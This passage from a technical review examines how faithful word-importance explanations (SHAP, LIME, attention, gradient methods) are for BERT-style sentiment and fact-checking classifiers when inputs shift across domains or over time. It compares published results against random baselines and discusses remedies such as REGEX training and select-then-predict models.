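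Hase and colleagues imagine a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words. Masking the word always leaves the same input, a single mask token, which the model never saw in sentiment training. Its output for that input therefore depends largely on the starting weights and the random seed. If the model gives "superb" a 0.9 probability of being positive and gives the mask 0.2, the word's importance is 0.7. With another seed, the mask might get 0.8, and the importance would be 0.1. Readers expect the score to reflect what the model learned about "superb". Hase and colleagues call such an explanation "socially misaligned" because it conveys something different from what people think it does.

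The method of removing tokens also affects accuracy. Researchers removed the same random tokens from each text in five ways and measured how far accuracy fell. Using mask tokens or blocking attention to the removed tokens generally reduced accuracy the least. On film reviews with BERT, replacing tokens with zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using mask tokens. Since the removed tokens were the same, the extra loss came from the method of removal.

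Their remedy is to train the model on incomplete texts too. For every training example, they add a copy that keeps the label but has most of its tokens removed at random. On average, accuracy on ordinary texts fell by only 0.7 points, while accuracy on incomplete texts improved by up to 22.9 points.

This training greatly changed the results of the explanation tests. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, a random search that tries many sets of words and keeps the best had a comprehensiveness of 0.56 with ordinary training and 0.32 with the new training. LIME fell from 0.52 to 0.36, which put it ahead of the random search, although the margins of error overlap. Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find words whose removal pushes the model's confidence to an extreme. A high score on an ordinary model can therefore partly measure how badly the model handles inputs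 with missing words.

By Hase and colleagues' own argument, a model trained on incomplete texts is a different model. This remedy therefore suits developers who can choose how to train, but it can't show whether an explanation of an already deployed model is faithful. For ordinary models, Hase and colleagues recommend mask tokens or blocked attention.

Covariate shift makes comprehensiveness harder to interpret, because removing words takes an already unfamiliar text even further from the training data. Suppose that comprehensiveness falls from 0.55 on familiar reviews to 0.30 on new ones. Removing random words from the same reviews can help explain the drop. If random removal lowers the model's confidence by 0.10 on familiar reviews but by 0.28 on new ones, the model is probably reacting to the gaps themselves. If it lowers confidence by 0.10 on both, the explanation has more likely become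 worse at finding the words that matter.

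## Measured effects of shifted inputs, and methods that reduce them

An explanation of an unfamiliar text should at least find words that matter more to the model than random words do. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) made this comparison for BERT in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*. They found that the usual faithfulness scores often rose on new kinds of review, although they had expected explanations to become less faithful.

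### BERT on unfamiliar reviews

Chrysostomou and Aletras used six sets of reviews in two groups. The first group contains SST (single sentences about films), IMDB film reviews and Yelp restaurant reviews. The second contains Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments. They fine-tuned BERT on each set, then explained its predictions on unseen reviews from that set and from the other two in the same group. This gave 12 combinations in which the test reviews came from a different set than the training reviews.

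The methods tested were raw attention, attention × gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a blank input. The baseline gave words random scores.

They measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but scaled both by the model's response to a blank input. Let $p$ be the model's confidence in the class it predicted from the full text $x$, and let $R$ be the highlighted words. In simplified form, the measures are

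$$D = p(x) - p(\text{blank}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{p(x) - p(x \text{ without } R)}{D}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = 1 - \frac{p(x) - p(R)}{D}$$

Negative differences count as zero. Higher scores are better for both measures, whereas lower scores were better for unscaled sufficiency. The researchers averaged the results for the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

Dividing by $D$ can raise a score even if the explanation is no better. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.90 on a familiar review, 0.70 without the highlighted words and 0.50 on a blank input. Comprehensiveness is 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50. On an unfamiliar review, confidence is 0.75, 0.60 without the highlighted words and still 0.50 on a blank input. Confidence falls by less when the words are removed, but comprehensiveness rises to 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.60.

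Across the five methods and 12 combinations, comprehensiveness was higher on the new source in 41 of 60 comparisons. A change in the random baseline explains much of this increase, because comprehensiveness for random scores rose in 10 of the 12 combinations. Sufficiency for random scores rose in only four combinations and fell in the other eight. Because the baseline can move in either direction, a raw score can hide a loss or exaggerate a gain.

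The model trained on Yelp shows how much the baseline matters. The table gives its sufficiency scores.

| Test reviews | Attention × gradient | Random scores | Margin over random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| SST | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| IMDB | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Attention × gradient's raw faithfulness scores improved on both new sources, with the larger improvement on SST. Its margin over the random score fell by more than half on SST and nearly doubled on IMDB.

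The other models gave equally mixed results. The margin for attention × gradient rose in six of the 12 combinations, fell in five and stayed the same in one. The counts were the same for comprehensiveness. Some of these changes were only 0.01, which rounding alone could produce, and Chrysostomou and Aletras report no margins of error for the faithfulness scores.

Attention × gradient was the only method that beat random scores on both measures in every combination. Gradient × input never beat random by more than 0.07 in comprehensiveness, even on reviews from the training domain, and this margin shrank in eight of the 12 combinations. When the model trained on instrument reviews was tested on pantry reviews, gradient × input scored 0.27, the same as random, and raw attention scored 0.22. The choice of method usually mattered more than the shift. In 10 of the 12 combinations, attention × gradient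 led gradient × input in sufficiency by more than its own margin over random changed under the shift. The exceptions were the models trained on IMDB and Yelp when they were tested on SST sentences.

### Subtracting or dividing by the random score

Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend using a method on new data only if it beats random scores, and treating a larger difference from those scores as a sign of greater faithfulness. But using the ratio instead of the difference can reverse a comparison between datasets. For the model trained on digital music, attention × gradient had a comprehensiveness of 0.32 on music reviews, compared with 0.13 for random scores. On pantry reviews, the figures were 0.46 and 0.21. The difference was larger on pantry reviews (0.25 versus 0.19), but the ratio was smaller (about 2.2 versus 2.5).

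The scaling by $D$ can cause this. If the highlighted words lower the model's confidence by $c$ and random words lower it by $c_0$, the two comparisons for one text are

$$\frac{c}{D} - \frac{c_0}{D} = \frac{c - c_0}{D}, \qquad \frac{c / D}{c_0 / D} = \frac{c}{c_0}$$

A smaller $D$ enlarges the difference but leaves the ratio unchanged, so the ratio is a better correction for comprehensiveness, although averaging over texts with different values of $D$ makes the cancellation inexact. The ratio doesn't correct sufficiency, because sufficiency subtracts the scaled fall from one, which leaves $D$ in both the difference and the ratio.

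### The effect of text length

The new reviews also differed in length. An average SST sentence has 17 tokens, compared with 153 for a Yelp review and about 247 for an IMDB review. This affects the test because the top 2% of tokens is about five tokens in an IMDB review but a third of a token in an SST sentence.

The next table groups the sufficiency margins for attention × gradient by whether the new texts were shorter or longer than the training texts.

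| Training reviews (average tokens) | Same source | Shorter texts | Longer texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (17) | 0.13 | none | 0.24 (Yelp), 0.22 (IMDB) |
| Yelp (154) | 0.09 | 0.04 (SST) | 0.16 (IMDB) |
| IMDB (241) | 0.23 | 0.11 (SST), 0.13 (Yelp) | none |
| Pantry goods (24) | 0.21 | none | 0.23 (music), 0.25 (instruments) |
| Digital music (38) | 0.22 | 0.22 (pantry) | 0.25 (instruments) |
| Instruments (66) | 0.18 | 0.17 (pantry), 0.17 (music) | none |

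The margin rose in all six cases with longer texts. With shorter texts, it fell in five cases and stayed the same in one. Comprehensiveness followed the same pattern with one exception and one tie. The paper does not discuss this, and 12 combinations of the same six datasets can't establish a cause. But the pattern suggests that some of the apparent change in faithfulness comes from how the test treats long and short texts. Comparing old and new reviews of similar length, and removing the same number of words from each, would help check this.

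Accuracy did not reliably predict the sufficiency margin. The model trained on IMDB had nearly the same F1 score on IMDB (91.1) and Yelp (91.0), but the margin for attention × gradient fell from 0.23 on IMDB to 0.13 on Yelp.

The shift was only approximately a covariate shift. Praise and complaints mean much the same in most reviews, but the datasets define their labels differently. For instance, SST leaves out neutral sentences, while Yelp counts three stars as positive. These differences don't directly affect sufficiency or comprehensiveness, which compare the model's outputs and never use the true labels. For a fixed model, a change in these scores must come from the texts.

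### Rankings from models with different training

Chrysostomou and Aletras also measured changes in the scores themselves. They compared two models' explanations for the same reviews, with one model trained on the source of those reviews and the other on a different source. This comparison shows the effect of different training data, whereas covariate shift changes the inputs to one model.

Overlap is the share of tokens that appeared in the top 20% for both models. Random scores gave an overlap of 0.20 to 0.24, attention × gradient 0.27 to 0.54, and gradient × input 0.61 to 0.72. But gradient × input was barely more faithful than random scores, so a method can give similar rankings for different models without finding the words that matter for either model's predictions.

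Low overlap between explanations can also reflect a real difference between the models. For the review "Work great and sound good", the models trained on instrument and digital music reviews gave more importance to "sound good", while the pantry model gave more to "Work great". Pantry reviews seldom mention sound, so the pantry model may well have relied on different words. The study did not compare models trained on the same data with different seeds, so we don't know how much of the disagreement would have occurred even with the same training data.

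### Older models and newer texts

The texts a deployed model reads can also shift over time, even when their subject stays the same. In *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on the older part of six datasets, then tested it on other texts from the same period and on texts from two later periods. They used the same five methods, plus LIME and two versions of SHAP. They divided every faithfulness score by the score for random words, so a ratio of 1 means that an explanation did no better than chance.

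The table compares attention × gradient on texts from the training period and from the latest period. X-FACT contains short factual claims and FactCheck contains possible misinformation.

| Dataset | F1 score | Sufficiency ratio | Comprehensiveness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News topics | 89.1 → 85.5 | 1.51 → 1.49 | 2.95 → 3.08 |
| X-FACT | 38.2 → 38.2 | 1.16 → 1.14 | 1.64 → 1.58 |
| FactCheck | 71.1 → 73.5 | 2.80 → 1.26 | 2.85 → 1.06 |
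| Digital music reviews | 69.3 → 58.2 | 1.31 → 1.16 | 2.71 → 2.52 |
| Pantry reviews | 69.6 → 68.1 | 2.18 → 2.06 | 2.14 → 2.12 |
| Yelp reviews | 60.3 → 61.0 | 2.16 → 2.39 | 2.52 → 2.27 |

On most datasets, the ratios changed little. On digital music, the model's F1 fell 11 points, but its explanations kept most of their advantage over random words. On FactCheck, by contrast, the model was slightly better on the newest stories than on the old ones, but removing the words that attention × gradient ranked highest had hardly more effect than removing random words.

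The other methods did at best slightly better on FactCheck. In the two later periods, the highest comprehensiveness ratio among the eight methods was 1.18. In the middle period, attention × gradient reached only 0.99. Zhao and colleagues say this method beats the random baseline by a large margin in all settings, but their own FactCheck results contradict that.

A ratio near 1 has two possible explanations. The model may have relied on evidence spread across so many words that removing a few hardly mattered, or its predictions for the newer texts may have been so fragile that they changed when almost any words were removed. In the second case, the highlighted words might still be important, but the test could no longer distinguish them from the rest. The size of the fall after random removal would help to tell these cases apart.

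The study calls the change temporal concept drift, meaning that the relation between inputs and labels changes over time. This differs from covariate shift, which is a change in the inputs, but the vocabulary also changed. For FactCheck, the highlighted words included "web", "site" and "published" in the older texts and "video", "social" and "post" in the newest. Comparing texts by date alone can't separate the two kinds of change.

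Changed labels can explain a fall in F1, but they don't change a fixed model's outputs or explanations, so the fall in the FactCheck ratios must have come from differences between the old and new texts. The experiment is therefore more relevant to covariate shift than the paper's title suggests, although it doesn't show which features of the texts caused the fall.

### A second classifier as a test

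As another check on the highlighted words, Zhao and colleagues trained a second classifier to predict BERT's answers from those words alone. If the words contain the evidence that BERT used, the second classifier should often agree with BERT.

The results conflicted with the sufficiency scores. DeepLift generally had lower sufficiency than gradient × input, but the second classifier usually agreed with BERT more often when given DeepLift's words. On the newer Yelp reviews, agreement was about 80% for DeepLift and 55% for gradient × input. Zhao and colleagues conclude that sufficiency isn't a trustworthy measure of faithfulness on newer texts, and doubt it on older texts too.

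The two tests measure slightly different things. The sufficiency test runs the original BERT on fragments, but that model was trained on full texts, so its output partly depends on how it handles missing words. The second classifier is trained on fragments, which avoids this problem. Its success shows that the fragments contain enough information to predict BERT's answer, but BERT may have used other words to reach that answer.

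A method's choice of words can itself reveal BERT's prediction. Suppose a method highlights commas whenever BERT predicts "true" and full stops whenever it predicts "false". The second classifier could learn this pattern and agree with BERT every time, although the punctuation had no effect on BERT. This may help explain why, on FactCheck, the second classifier agreed with BERT almost perfectly in every period when it was given the words selected by attention × gradient. In the two later periods, those words had almost no more influence on BERT than random words, so the near-perfect agreement is weak evidence that the explanations stayed faithful.

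### Film reviews and tweets

Newer work compares more kinds of transformer but is less informative about shift. In July 2026, Firmawan and Darnoto reported tests of BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and DeBERTa in *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models*. They fine-tuned each model once to classify IMDB film reviews and once to detect hate speech in tweets. Then they masked the one, three or five words with the highest scores and measured the average change in the model's confidence. The table shows the results for five words, in percentage points.

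| Model | Film reviews, SHAP | Film reviews, attention | Tweets, SHAP | Tweets, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 42.7 | 28.4 | 33.8 | 21.3 |
| RoBERTa | 47.1 | 31.7 | 37.4 | 23.5 |
| DistilBERT | 38.5 | 26.1 | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| DeBERTa | 49.3 | 33.2 | 39.8 | 25.1 |

SHAP found more influential words than last-layer attention in every comparison, which is useful evidence for choosing between the two. But the test counts a rise in confidence the same as a fall, so it doesn't show whether SHAP gave the words the right signs.

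Firmawan and Darnoto trained separate models for each dataset, so no model was trained on one domain and tested on the other. The task also changed, from labeling text as positive or negative to labeling it as hateful or not hateful. They interpret the smaller changes on tweets as lower faithfulness in a harder domain, but the comparison measures faithfulness on two different tasks, without covariate shift in either.

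The smaller changes may have other causes too. Only 5.8% of the tweets contain hate speech, so a model will usually predict "not hateful", and masking a few words will seldom make a harmless tweet look hateful. Text length should make the changes larger on tweets, since five words are about 2% of an average film review but almost a quarter of an average tweet. Without a random baseline, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the explanations. SHAP's relative advantage over attention was slightly larger on tweets. For BERT, its figure was 1.50 times that of attention on film reviews and 1.59 times on tweets.

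The researchers also explained 50 neutral sentences, such as "This situation seems difficult to understand", with the models from both tasks. They report consistency of 0.55 to 0.64 for SHAP and 0.36 to 0.47 for attention. The paper defines consistency as the rank correlation between SHAP and attention, which would give one number for each model and dataset, but the table gives separate numbers for SHAP and attention. Perhaps each number compares the film-review version of a model with its hate-speech version. If so, the figures measure how much the rankings change when a model is trained on a different task, as in the comparison between differently trained BERT models.

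### The untested LRP methods

Chrysostomou and Aletras, Zhao and colleagues, and Firmawan and Darnoto didn't test CP-LRP or AttnLRP, so their results don't show whether conserving relevance makes an explanation more reliable on unfamiliar inputs. They also didn't measure violation ratios, so they didn't establish whether a shift makes wrong signs more common.

The closest evidence about CP-LRP comes from attention × gradient, which gives the same scores in a model with one attention head and a linear readout. Its good results on unfamiliar reviews are therefore mildly encouraging for CP-LRP. But the two methods can rank words very differently in a 12-layer model like BERT. CP-LRP follows relevance through all the layers to the input words, whereas attention × gradient scores positions at an attention layer, where each position may already contain information from several words.

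A shift could affect AttnLRP differently because this method also propagates relevance through the softmax, whose derivative can shrink when new texts increase the attention scores. CP-LRP skips this derivative but would not capture any change in how a word affects the attention weights.

A direct test would keep one trained model fixed and use both methods to explain old and new texts of similar length. It would remove the same number of words from each text, compare the effect with that of removing random words, and repeat the experiment on models with different training seeds. It would also count violations to show whether the signs stayed correct.

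### Training a model for more faithful explanations

The remaining experiments change the model instead of the explanation method. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, Li, He and colleagues (2023) suspected that explanations are fragile partly because the models themselves are fragile. Their method, REGEX, adds two kinds of training to ordinary fine-tuning.

The first makes the model less sensitive to small changes in its input. One part of this training searches for the small change $\delta$ to the word embeddings that most alters the output, then penalises the model for the difference:

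$$\mathcal{L}_{at} = \max_{\delta}\; \ell\big(f(x + \delta),\, f(x)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model's output and $\ell$ measures the difference between two outputs. Another penalty grows with the gradient of the model's error with respect to the input, so training reduces how sharply the error changes when an embedding changes slightly.

The second kind of training teaches the model's attention to agree with its attributions:

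1. Score every token with integrated gradients.
2. Mask the tokens with the lowest scores to produce a shortened text $\tilde x$.
3. Compare the model's attention on both texts with the integrated-gradients scores, and penalise any difference.

The penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{kl} = D_{KL}\big(\mathrm{att}(x);\, IG(x)\big) + D_{KL}\big(\mathrm{att}(\tilde x);\, IG(x)\big)$$

where $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The model should learn to attend to the important words and ignore the rest, whether or not the unimportant words are present. REGEX needs no human-marked evidence. Training takes 2.1 times as long, but the finished model runs at the usual speed.

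Li and colleagues used the same six review datasets as Chrysostomou and Aletras. For models trained on SST, the scores they print beside their own match the earlier study's to two decimal places. The table compares the margins of attention × gradient over random scores.

| Training → test reviews | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, REGEX | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, REGEX |
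|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST → SST | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| SST → IMDB | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| SST → Yelp | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| IMDB → IMDB | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.54 |

REGEX improved every margin over random scores here, including those on new sources. In one case, the raw score fell even though the margin grew slightly. For the SST model on Yelp reviews, the sufficiency of attention × gradient fell from 0.56 to 0.51, while random scores fell further, from 0.32 to 0.24. Li and colleagues report that REGEX improves faithfulness measures in all settings, but in this case that is true only after subtracting random scores.

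REGEX made explanations more faithful overall in these tests, but it didn't consistently make them less sensitive to the source of the text. With ordinary training, the SST model's sufficiency margin was larger on IMDB and Yelp than on SST. With REGEX, it was smaller on those datasets than on SST, because the biggest improvement came on the familiar SST sentences. The comprehensiveness margins remained larger on the new sources than on SST.

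Part of the gain could also come from the similarity between training and test inputs. The model is trained on texts in which only the less important words are missing, much like the fragments in a sufficiency test, while an ordinary model is not. The improvement in comprehensiveness is harder to explain this way, since that test removes the important words instead. The two papers also list slightly different percentages of words for their averages, so the comparison may not be exact.

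The penalties on sensitivity make the output change less around each training text, but covariate shift can move inputs far from those texts, where the training gives no guarantee. REGEX and Hase and colleagues' training on incomplete texts both produce a different model, so neither can improve the explanations of a model already in use.

### Classifiers that read only selected words

A more drastic approach is to show the classifier only part of the text. In a select-then-predict model, one component selects words and another makes the prediction from those words alone, so the selection includes everything the second component read.

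Chrysostomou and Aletras tested two such designs under shift. FRESH uses an attribution method to select words from a trained BERT model, then trains a second BERT model on the selections. HardKuma trains the selector and classifier together and uses an LSTM instead of a transformer. Its selector samples from a probability distribution that allows almost yes-or-no choices while letting gradients pass through during training.

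The paper reports that HardKuma's F1 was not significantly different from that of an LSTM with access to the full text in nine of the 12 shifted combinations. In some of these, the difference was not significant because HardKuma's results varied widely or because both models failed. When the models were trained on SST and tested on IMDB, HardKuma averaged 65.7 and the LSTM 71.9, but HardKuma's standard deviation over five runs was 15.1, so the six-point gap was not significant. When they were trained on IMDB and tested on Yelp, HardKuma scored 47.2 and the LSTM 41.0, both below the score of about 50 that guessing would give on Yelp's two equally common classes.

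FRESH with attention × gradient had higher F1 scores than HardKuma in most combinations, partly because it uses BERT. Its results under shift ranged from excellent to very poor:

| Training → test reviews | BERT with the full text | FRESH with attention × gradient |
|---|---|---|
| SST → Yelp | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| IMDB → Yelp | 91.0 | 87.8 |
| Yelp → IMDB | 88.6 | 78.0 |
| Yelp → SST | 86.8 | 59.3 |

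Zhao and colleagues found that FRESH's accuracy on newer texts usually changed in line with that of the ordinary full-text BERT model. On FactCheck, FRESH was slightly better than the full-text model in every period. On digital music reviews, FRESH's F1 fell from 63.6 to 50.2, while the full-text model's fell from 69.3 to 58.2.

The guarantee also covers only the second component, the classifier. The selector reads the whole text, so a word hidden from the classifier can still affect the answer by changing which words the selector passes on. In "Service? Good food, horrible service", the selector might pass on "horrible" because the first word is "Service". If it were "Food", the selector might pass on "good" instead. The explanation would correctly list the only word the classifier read, but would leave out the first word, which determined the selector's choice.
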